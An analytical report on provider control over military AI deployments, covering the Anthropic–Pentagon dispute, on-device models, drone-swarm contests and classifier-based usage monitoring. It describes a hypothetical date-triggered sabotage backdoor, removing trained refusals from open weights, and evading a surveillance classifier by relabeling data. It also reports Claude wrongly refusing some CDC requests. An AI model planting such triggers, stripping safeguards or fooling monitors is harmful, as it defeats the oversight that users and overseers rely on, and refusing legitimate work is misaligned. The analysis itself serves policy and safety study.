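By the hearing in California on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government was stressing the danger of future updates. Its lawyer, James Harlow, argued that Anthropic could build its policy views into each new version as hidden restrictions. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the government had turned to this argument only after learning that the company had no control over the model after deployment. The government had written in a brief that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

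Lin read the government's position as a concession that the original risk was "entirely unfounded", because the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model. The Pentagon had also audited its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but the Washington appeals court later upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

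The evidence against a remote kill switch is strong, but a provider could sabotage a model without remote access. It could train the model to give useless answers whenever a prompt contains a date after, say, 1 June, and this would work even on an air-gapped server. Nobody produced any sign that Anthropic had done this or planned to.

A trick of that kind would also be a poor way to do what Michael originally feared, because Anthropic would have to choose the date before delivery, without knowing what the military would be doing on that date. Anthropic could not read the prompts, so it would have to learn about a particular operation some other way before it could object. A hidden refusal triggered by the content of a request would be more selective, which makes Harlow's argument harder to dismiss than Michael's. But Anthropic would have to put that refusal into the model before delivery,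 and it would give the company no control over a copy that is already running.

### Claude stayed in use after the break

The military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran one day after Hegseth announced the designation, according to WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was still a key part of the campaign. Two of the Post's sources said the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready.

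This was consistent with Hegseth's order, which gave the Pentagon up to six months to move to another service. But not every part of the military carried on as before. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. At the July hearing, Harlow gave 30 September as the completion date. Vincent reported in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", but that some classified systems had not yet moved. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. He named replacements from Google, OpenAI and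 xAI, as well as open-weight models including Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in saying that the change went smoothly, since Palantir sells the ability to switch between models.

Claude's continued use shows that a model can keep working even when the relationship between its provider and a customer breaks down completely. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could not have turned the model off, because there is no sign that Anthropic tried. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The undisputed facts in the court record are better evidence that Anthropic lacked access.

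The Pentagon's continued use of the model also casts some doubt on how seriously it took the danger of sabotage. A military that expected its supplier to disable a model during an operation would have good reason not to use it when starting a war. A more charitable explanation is that the Pentagon had no substitute ready. Michael told reporters in September that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", and commanders sometimes have to use equipment they distrust. His email to Anthropic on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, is harder to explain, because he wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

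Removing Claude was slow even for the people who ran the servers. Scientific American explained that staff had to take out each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. One interviewee said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. A firewall block works on an online service because requests cross the agency's network boundary, but it doesn't affect a model installed inside that boundary.

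### Does the operator matter more than the location?

Claude Gov was a cloud deployment. Heather Roff, the researcher who primarily wrote the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles, described Maven to WBUR as software on Amazon's cloud, with Claude as one component. Anthropic still had almost no technical control over the model after delivery.

The government also began using OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. OpenAI says it kept far more control over its classified deployment, because it runs its own safety stack there. It has not published enough to show how much control that gives it in practice:

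| Power | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account | What is not public about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the only copy | No | Models run only in the cloud | Who stores the weights, and who could copy them |
| See the use | No access to prompts or risk scores | Classifiers check for breaches of its red lines | Whether staff can read prompts or only the classifiers' results |
| Stop the use | No | It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Whether it can block a request or shut the model down |
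| Change behaviour | Only by offering a new version | It can update the classifiers | Whether the Pentagon must approve each update |
| Set terms | Yes, through its partners | Yes, in its agreement with the Pentagon | Much of the contract, including the section on system oversight |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, control depends more on who administers the server than on where it is. An administrator with a network connection can read logs, block requests and replace files from another continent. A provider could therefore control a model on its own server inside a military base as long as its staff kept the administrator accounts, and could lose control anywhere, even in a commercial data centre, by giving those accounts to someone else.

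A server's location still affects how a provider can use its administrator rights. On an air-gapped network, nobody can log in from the company's offices, so the provider needs people with security clearances who can reach the system from inside. OpenAI says it has such people. But clearance rules would restrict what they could report to colleagues without clearance. If the executives who would decide whether to end the contract lack clearance, an engineer who saw a breach might be unable to describe it to them.

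"Operator" can also mean several parties at once. Amazon may maintain the machines, Palantir may run the application, OpenAI may run the classifiers, and a military administrator may decide which programs can connect to each other. OpenAI would then control its safety stack only as long as requests passed through it. If the administrator could send requests straight to the model, OpenAI's full discretion over the classifiers would have very little effect. OpenAI has published nothing that rules out such direct access.

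A safety stack that worked as OpenAI describes could also give the company something close to the power Michael feared Anthropic having. If OpenAI can tighten a classifier at its own discretion, and the classifier can block requests, the company can interrupt a military operation. The Pentagon may accept this because it trusts OpenAI more, and trust was the reason its lawyers eventually stressed in the Anthropic case. Alternatively, the stack may only record suspicious requests, or OpenAI may need the Pentagon's permission to change it.

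The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information published. He was hardly neutral, having just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, but his company had more experience than OpenAI of putting models on classified networks. Whether he was right depends largely on whether OpenAI's stack can refuse a request and whether anyone at the Pentagon can bypass it.

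## What happens when the weights run on the device itself?

When a model runs inside a drone or on a soldier's laptop, whoever holds the device has the weights, the software around them and every prompt. How much this matters depends on how good a model can fit on a small computer, and the main limit is memory.

### How large a model a device can run

Engineers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which are, near enough, its weights. The memory they take up, in bytes, is

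parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters needs 10 GB of memory, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB. These are minimums, because the computer also needs memory for its operating system and for the intermediate results the model keeps about the text so far.

Memory also limits speed. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the chip has to read the weights it uses out of memory. With only one person using the model, the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so

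tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read from memory.

NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots and vehicles, has 128 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 273 GB per second and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts, according to NVIDIA's specifications. It could run the 20-billion-parameter model at about 27 tokens per second at most (273 GB per second ÷ 10 GB per token), which is faster than most people read. The older Jetson Orin NX is about the size of a credit card, so it suits a small drone better, but it has much less memory and bandwidth.

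A portable field server can hold several of the graphics cards that data centres use. NVIDIA lists its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition at 96 GB, 1,597 GB per second and up to 600 watts. The table applies both formulas to these machines, assuming that the server's cards share the work perfectly:

| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed limit, 20 billion parameters at 4 bits | Room for a trillion parameters at 4 bits? |
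|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10 tokens/s | No |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 27 tokens/s | No |
| Server with four RTX PRO 6000 cards | 384 GB | 6,388 GB/s | 639 tokens/s | No |
| Server with six RTX PRO 6000 cards | 576 GB | 9,582 GB/s | 958 tokens/s | Yes, with 76 GB to spare |

Real speeds fall well short of these limits, especially on the servers, because the cards lose time exchanging results. But the table still gives a rough idea of where a model can run. A very large one fits in a vehicle that can supply 3.6 kilowatts to its cards, but not in a drone.

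A language model on the drone can be slower than one in a data centre. To write a 40-token order, the Orin NX would need at least 4 seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres. Thor would need 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres. In the earlier example, the drone covered only 22 metres while waiting for the satellite link and data centre. Running the model on board protects it from jamming, but a far smaller program still has to do the final steering.

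Power is the other constraint. If a drone can hover for half an hour on a 100 watt-hour battery, its motors draw about 200 watts. A Thor at full power would add 130 watts and cut the flight to about 18 minutes, before counting the computer's weight.

### Fitting more ability into less memory

The simplest way to get a large model's abilities onto hardware of this size is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Most models come out of training with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.31 becomes 6 steps, or 0.30, and −0.12 becomes −2 steps, or −0.10. Each error is small, and many cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products.

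Kurtic and colleagues ran over half a million evaluations of quantized Llama models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024, published in revised form in 2025). Models in an 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy. Models in an 8-bit integer format lost 1 to 3%, and those with 4-bit weights did about as well as the integer models. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 therefore cuts the memory they need by three quarters with little loss of accuracy. Below 4 bits, accuracy falls quickly, so quantization alone cannot shrink a trillion-parameter model to fit in a drone.

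Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its 671-billion-parameter model R1 by training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the first attempt. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, compared with 55.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

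Distillation is a problem for a provider that relies on keeping its weights in the cloud, because distilling a large model requires only its answers, which every customer receives. The provider can forbid customers to train on those answers and can look for accounts that collect them in bulk, but some of the model's ability can still end up on a device without its weights leaving the data centre.

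A third method is to use only part of the model for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model published in August 2025, has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. Each of its layers contains 32 blocks called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. About a third of the parameters in use are stored at 16 bits each and the rest at roughly 4, so the chip reads about 3.7 GB per token. Thor's limit is then about 74 tokens per second, nearly three times its limit for the ordinary 20-billion-parameter model. This design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token but still needs all trillion in memory.

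The military can also split the work between a small model on the device and a large one on a server. Narayan and colleagues tested a version of this in *Minions* (2025). A hosted model broke a question about long documents into small tasks, a local model read the documents to complete those tasks, and the hosted model combined the results. The pair kept 97.9% of the hosted model's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost of sending it everything. The hosted model's provider could still refuse its share of the work, but would see only the pieces sent to the server. If the link failed, the soldier would have only the small model.

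### What the small model loses

Small models lose more knowledge than reasoning ability, as OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b show. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 71.5% and the large one 80.1%. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts that the models had to answer without looking anything up, the small model got 6.7% right and the large one 16.8%. The small model rarely declined to answer, and it answered 91% of the questions incorrectly.

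That is a serious fault in a model that a medic or a pilot might consult out of radio contact. Storing manuals on the device for the model to search would help, and so would further training on the relevant subject. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds offline assistants for soldiers, trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the company reported that the resulting model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading hosted model, on nearly all of its military tests. EdgeRunner wrote those tests itself, so the results may overstate the model's ability. Still, a small model doesn't need broad general knowledge to be useful to an infantry platoon.

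Small models are also improving fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of any size from six to twelve months earlier. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months. Going from a trillion parameters to 20 billion takes between five and six halvings, so at that rate a model that fits on a Thor would match today's trillion-parameter models in about 20 months.

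Both estimates rest on benchmarks, where small models often do better than they do in practice, and the trend may not last. The best models also keep improving, so the model on a device can stay a year behind them indefinitely. That lag wouldn't matter for some military jobs. Once a small model can reliably turn a spoken order into a command, for example, the user gains little from a better one. A provider that keeps its best model in the cloud has more leverage over work where being ahead of the enemy matters, such as finding flaws in software.

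### What armed forces run in the field

Most American military personnel still use these models over a network. The Pentagon's main AI portal added ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026, alongside Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Field units and intelligence offices often need models that work offline. Before gpt-oss, some contractors couldn't use OpenAI's models because the models "could only be accessed online", according to a November 2025 WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*.

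The same WIRED article reported that the Army and the Air Force were about to test EdgeRunner's version of gpt-oss. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre whose analyst WIRED interviewed, describes the attraction as "secure, offline, and customizable" systems. But gpt-oss handles only text, so it cannot interpret a drone's video or a radio intercept without other programs.

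Cloud companies sell offline hardware too. Google's air-gapped appliance, on general sale since 2024, is a rugged portable box with software for translating text, recognising speech and reading documents. In August 2025 Google began offering Gemini, whose weights it does not publish, on air-gapped servers at customers' own sites.

Smaller firms are aiming their products at individual units. At a special operations trade show in 2026, Legion Intelligence displayed a laptop-class computer called Centurion III and packages of AI agents for particular military roles, according to *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026). *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) described a pilot programme in the Pacific to get advanced AI tools "all the way to the edge".

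Field devices can also keep working without the cloud if they are connected in a mesh, where they can share a portable server. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Marines were looking at software for this from the company Ditto, which says it can build a network from "whatever transports the customer brings".

These examples are mostly tests, pilots and products for sale. They show that the hardware exists and that the military wants it, but they provide much less evidence about how many units rely on a language model in combat.

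Scout AI, an American defence start-up, makes software called Fury that turns a plain-language objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that Fury has done this on real hardware "without scripted control or manual intervention". According to NextGen Defense, it checks the mission plan, gives each vehicle a role and adjusts the tasks as it goes. WIRED reported in February 2026 that in one demonstration the system found a truck and blew it up. An open-weight model with over 100 billion parameters interpreted the order and directed models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles. Scout AI had removed the large model's restrictions and did not say which model it was. By the memory formula, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on an Orin NX.

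The large model could run in a secure cloud or on an air-gapped computer at the site. Its original developer would have had no say in either case and may not know that Scout AI chose its model.

### The $100 million drone-swarm contest

The Pentagon wants software of this kind that works with any maker's vehicles. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, launched a contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The contest offers up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a whole fleet, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had until 25 January to apply. They must complete each stage to advance, and those that perform well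 can move straight to follow-on contracts.

Each drone now needs at least one trained operator for almost everything it does. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes guidance for bidders on software that should handle orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". The guidance requires this orchestrator to work with an intermittent connection, and warns that it may eventually have to run "in a disconnected, edge environment without access to the cloud". Operators must get a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, so that they do not falsely assume they are in control.

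The contest had five phases over six months, starting with software only and moving to live vehicles later. The later phases included "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, "launch to termination". ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, also quotes a defence official as saying at the contest's launch that the technology would affect the systems' "lethality".

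OpenAI did not submit its own bid, but two defence companies that named it as a partner won places, one of them Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles. Under Applied Intuition's submission, OpenAI's technology would help translate voice commands into digital instructions as part of "mission control". Two people familiar with the matter said the technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a weaker source that relays other outlets' reporting, adds that OpenAI would supply only its open-source model and help install it.

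The other AI companies took different positions. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI won a place in the contest and were reportedly working together on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Elon Musk, who runs both, had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Google also won a place but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

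Anthropic applied during its dispute with the Pentagon, which did not select it. Anthropic proposed using Claude both to translate a commander's intent and to coordinate the fleet, a larger job than OpenAI's. One person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that it involved no autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and that a human could monitor the system and stop it. Anthropic therefore thought the work was within its red lines. Being able to stop a swarm is a weaker safeguard than having to approve each strike, particularly if jamming has cut the link.

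If the bid had reached a later stage that required the orchestrator to run without the cloud, Anthropic would have had to let the military put a copy of Claude's weights in the field, use a different model there, or drop out. A bidder using gpt-oss, whose weights are publicly available, would not have faced that choice.

The contest has run past its six-month schedule. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon said it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So it is unclear whether either of OpenAI's partners is still competing, or how far their software has progressed.

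### Does this fit OpenAI's cloud-only promise?

Two weeks after Bloomberg reported OpenAI's part in the contest, OpenAI assured the public that its models would stay in the cloud under its new agreement with the Pentagon. On a narrow reading, the two don't conflict, because the agreement covers models that OpenAI hosts for classified work, while gpt-oss had been free for anyone to download since the previous August. OpenAI could not have promised to keep gpt-oss off edge devices, since it had already given up any means of doing so.

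Someone who heard Altman tell staff that OpenAI would keep its models off edge systems would probably not guess that one of them could run in the field as part of a drone swarm's controls. If OpenAI does help a partner install gpt-oss, it is doing more than publishing the model's weights. The reports do not establish where the partners' software runs, and "mission control" could mean a server in a data centre or a laptop in a truck.

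In the contest, OpenAI restricts what the model is used for, and that restriction would apply wherever the model ran. A translator that turns "left" into a heading change seems very different from an autonomous weapon. If the bids use gpt-oss, a separate program must first turn the speech into text, which gpt-oss would then rewrite as a structured command with fields for the vehicle, action, place and any conditions.

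In one sample order from the guidance, quoted by Breaking Defense, the vehicles must stay where they are, save power and await new instructions "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or specify how the vehicles should respond to one, so a program or the person giving the order has to fill those gaps. If the translating model writes "attack" in the action field because that seems the most likely meaning, it has made a decision about the use of force. A careful designer would make the model leave the field blank and prompt the operator. But the Pentagon also wants software that can adapt its plan without stopping for new instructions, since jamming may prevent the operator from answering.

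Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control the drones' behaviour, The Decoder reports. OpenAI can write that limit into an agreement with Applied Intuition. If OpenAI hosted the model, it could also check for requests that went beyond translation. But with gpt-oss running on the partner's machine, an engineer could add "choose the best target" to the instructions, and OpenAI would receive no notice.

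The Pentagon has shown it is willing to let software handle more of an attack. A day after the contest opened, it released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one "brain" drone led three others into simulated tanks. According to Breaking Defense, the narrator said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told the publication that a human had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. These accounts differ on whether a person or the lead drone chose the targets, and the video alone is not enough to tell which is right.

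### Which powers survive a copy?

The provider first loses sole possession of the weights, and for a published model that loss is permanent. gpt-oss-20b is a file of about 14 GB, which can be copied to a fast memory stick in well under a minute. If OpenAI deleted it from every site it controls, the copies on military laptops would be unaffected. A copy of an unpublished model on a drone is safer at first, because only one customer has it. But drones crash and soldiers lose equipment, and an enemy who recovers the memory chip may recover the model too, unless the provider or the military has encrypted it or built in some other hardware lock.

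The provider also can no longer see how the model is used. A device can store a log and upload it when it next has a connection, but the holder decides whether to turn this on and who receives the log. The provider can't stop the model by closing an account, because an offline model doesn't need one.

The power to change the model passes to whoever holds the weights, who can often easily remove even the refusals that the provider trained into them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues did this without retraining. They gave harmful and harmless requests to 13 open-weight chat models and compared the numbers inside each model as it processed them. The average difference between the two kinds of request gave a pattern associated with refusing. When the researchers altered the weights so that the models could no longer produce that pattern,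 the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability.

Military developers have a practical reason to remove a model's refusals, since a medic may ask about nerve agents to treat a patient who has inhaled one. EdgeRunner measured how often models refuse in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), using questions written by Army and special forces veterans. The model that refused most often rejected 98.2% of the questions. The company then removed the refusal pattern from its version of gpt-oss-20b. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Researchers are working on training that would be harder to undo, but refusals are easy to remove from an ordinary open-weight model.

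A developer keeps the legal power to set terms when its model runs on someone else's device, but the value of that power depends on who has the copy. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, banned military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, adapting it to gather intelligence and answer questions relevant to operations. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back, and suing the academy for breach of contract would have had little practical value.

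The researchers had added only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which is tiny by the field's standards, and Reuters found no evidence that ChatBIT was in service. Still, the case shows that Meta's ban did not stop a user who was willing to ignore it. American contractors had more reason to respect the ban, because Meta could sue them in American courts and the Pentagon would not welcome the dispute. Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

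OpenAI asked for much less when it published gpt-oss. The models come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what they are used for, and a short usage policy that asks users to comply with the law. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". It didn't need to negotiate for this with gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already granted nearly the same permission to everyone. In May 2026, the Pentagon also signed agreements with NVIDIA and Reflection, two companies that favour open weights.

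## Can a provider tell whether its usage limits are being kept?

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that its usage limits are being kept, using its own classifiers, with cleared staff as a further check. It lists three "red lines" for its Pentagon work: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

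Verifying that nobody has broken the usage limits is harder than catching an occasional breach, because a week without alarms is evidence of compliance only if the software would have detected a breach.

### What a classifier has to work with

A safety stack typically uses classifiers in four steps:

1. A person or a program sends a request. The stack passes a copy to a classifier, along with any attached documents or pictures.
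2. The classifier gives the request a score for each forbidden category, for example 0.83 out of 1 for surveillance of Americans.
3. The stack compares the score with a threshold that the provider has chosen. If the score is higher, the stack blocks the request or saves it for a person to read.
4. When the model has answered, another classifier can score the answer in the same way.

The classifiers receive the model's input and output text, and perhaps the account name, the time and earlier messages. They receive no information about what happens to the answer after it leaves the server.

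OpenAI's limits depend heavily on facts of that kind. Its contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control. To apply this rule, a classifier would have to determine whether the answer controls a weapon, whether a person has to approve it first, and whether policy requires that approval for that weapon. The surveillance clause that OpenAI added on 2 March forbids "deliberate" tracking of Americans, so a classifier applying it would have to determine what the user intended.

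Developers build a classifier by training a small model on examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. OpenAI has plenty of examples from ChatGPT, but it had worked only on unclassified government projects before this agreement, according to Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* So it would have had few real examples of classified military planning. Its classifiers could improve as requests accumulated, if the Pentagon let OpenAI's staff use those requests for training.

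### Amodei's memo and OpenAI's answer

Dario Amodei estimated in a memo of 27 February, which leaked on 4 March, that this kind of safeguard is "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is in the loop, whether the data it receives concerns Americans or foreigners, and whether customers handed the data over willingly or somebody bought it "in sketchier ways". He added that models' refusals are unreliable because jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

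Suppose an office has location records for 50,000 phones in Ohio and wants to know which owners attend the same meetings. A classifier might flag the request because it contains American phone numbers and street names. The office could replace each phone with a code and each place with a grid number, and tell the model that the phones belong to foreign soldiers. The model could still work out who meets whom, but the text would no longer show that the owners are American. An honest analyst could give the model the same false description by accident if the data arrived mislabeled.

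The percentages were Amodei's "general sense", not a measurement. The day after the memo leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. He neither defended nor withdrew the argument about what information is available to a model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, much of the anger was about other passages, such as one calling OpenAI's staff "gullible".

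Some of the memo's harshest criticism was of a classifier that Palantir had offered to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei believed Palantir thought Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, and was offering something to placate them or to hide from them what was happening. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business, so this criticism does not apply to OpenAI's own safety stack.

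Before the memo leaked, OpenAI had argued that other AI companies relied mainly on usage policies, and that several layers of protection work better than one. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote on LinkedIn that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". She said the Pentagon did not mind what OpenAI's models refused, as long as the company didn't try to govern military operations through a usage policy.

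This is a good answer to Anthropic in particular, which could not read Claude Gov's risk scores. If OpenAI's safeguards were 20% real, OpenAI would still know more than Anthropic did. But it would be far from able to verify that nobody has crossed a red line.

Both sides were also arguing about software whose details were not yet settled. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reports that the two sides had three months to work out the technical mechanisms and the specific uses.

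### A million requests a day

Even a classifier that recognises most forbidden requests produces a lot of work. Suppose the military sends a hosted model a million requests a day, and 100 of them are forbidden. The classifier flags 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it raises

0.90 × 100 = 90 real alarms

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms,

or about 10,090 in all. Fewer than one in a hundred is real, and ten forbidden requests get through unnoticed. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reading them all takes 336 hours a day, which is 42 people working eight-hour shifts. All of them would need security clearances.

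Because forbidden requests are so rare, a classifier that flags 90% of them must wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 permitted requests for at least half of its alarms to be correct.

A provider can do better by passing the flagged requests to a second, slower classifier. If the second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 181 alarms, 81 of them real, and one person could read them in about six hours. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because if one classifier misclassifies a medic's question about nerve agents, the other probably will too.

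Counting alarms by account may work better still. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 accounts that each send 1,000. An ordinary account raises about ten false alarms a day. If one account sends all 100 forbidden requests, it raises about 99 alarms and stands out. OpenAI's classifiers could therefore be quite good at finding a large, organised surveillance programme, which matters more than finding one officer's bad request. But the method needs separate accounts. If everyone reaches the model through one application with a single login, the provider has only one total, and 90 extra alarms among 10,000 are easy to miss.

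False alarms also cause problems for the customer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem after learning of it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but government lawyers later cited the incident among the reasons for losing trust in the company.

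The incident also shows that users have a reason to complain when a legitimate request fails but will normally keep quiet when a forbidden one succeeds. A provider that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them over time.

### One request, two uses

The 90% in that example depends on forbidden requests looking different from permitted ones, and often they don't. For instance, a user might send an aerial photograph and ask the model to label each vehicle and give its position. The model might answer that there is a missile launcher at a certain grid reference.

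Suppose two headquarters send a model the same photograph and the same request, and both get the answer that the photograph shows a launcher. In one, an analyst compares the answer with a radar report from the same morning, decides that the launcher is a decoy and takes no action. In the other, a program finds the word "launcher" in the answer and sends the position to a drone, which attacks. A classifier that uses only the photograph, the request and the answer has to give both cases the same score.

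Adjusting the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the model receives 100,000 requests like this in a day, and 1,000 of them feed automatic strikes. If a classifier flags 1% of the requests, it raises 1,000 alarms, of which ten are real on average. If it flags 90%, it raises 90,000 alarms, of which 900 are real on average. Either way, about one alarm in a hundred is real, the same rate as if the provider had picked requests at random.

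The timing of requests might help a little. A program may send one every two seconds all night, which no analyst could do by hand. But analysts also use software that sends pictures in batches and saves the results for the morning, so speed alone proves little. The provider could add a box for users to tick to confirm that a person will review the answer, but whoever connects the model to the drones could set the software to tick it every time.

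Such requests are likely to be common. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the work leading up to an autonomous strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, runs on large algorithms in the cloud. To tell the two headquarters apart, OpenAI would need evidence from the receiving end, such as the drone program's settings or a record of each officer's approval, both of which the military holds.

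### Logs without a connection

A provider that hosts a model can at least act on what its classifiers find. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud networks make a system easier to cut off if something goes wrong. A classifier can still run on a drone or an air-gapped server, because it is much smaller than the model it monitors. But it cannot alert the provider from there, so the most it can do for the provider is write a log for somebody to read later.

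Edge devices usually have enough storage to keep a log of how the model is used. If a request and its answer take up 4 kilobytes, a laptop that handles 1,000 a day fills about 1.5 GB in a year. Images need more space. A drone that saves one 200-kilobyte image every second produces 720 MB an hour, so a 128 GB memory card holds about a week of continuous flying. The log could also include the time, the user, the classifier's score, the fingerprint of the model's weights and the name of the program that received each answer, which is the item missing from the example of the two headquarters.

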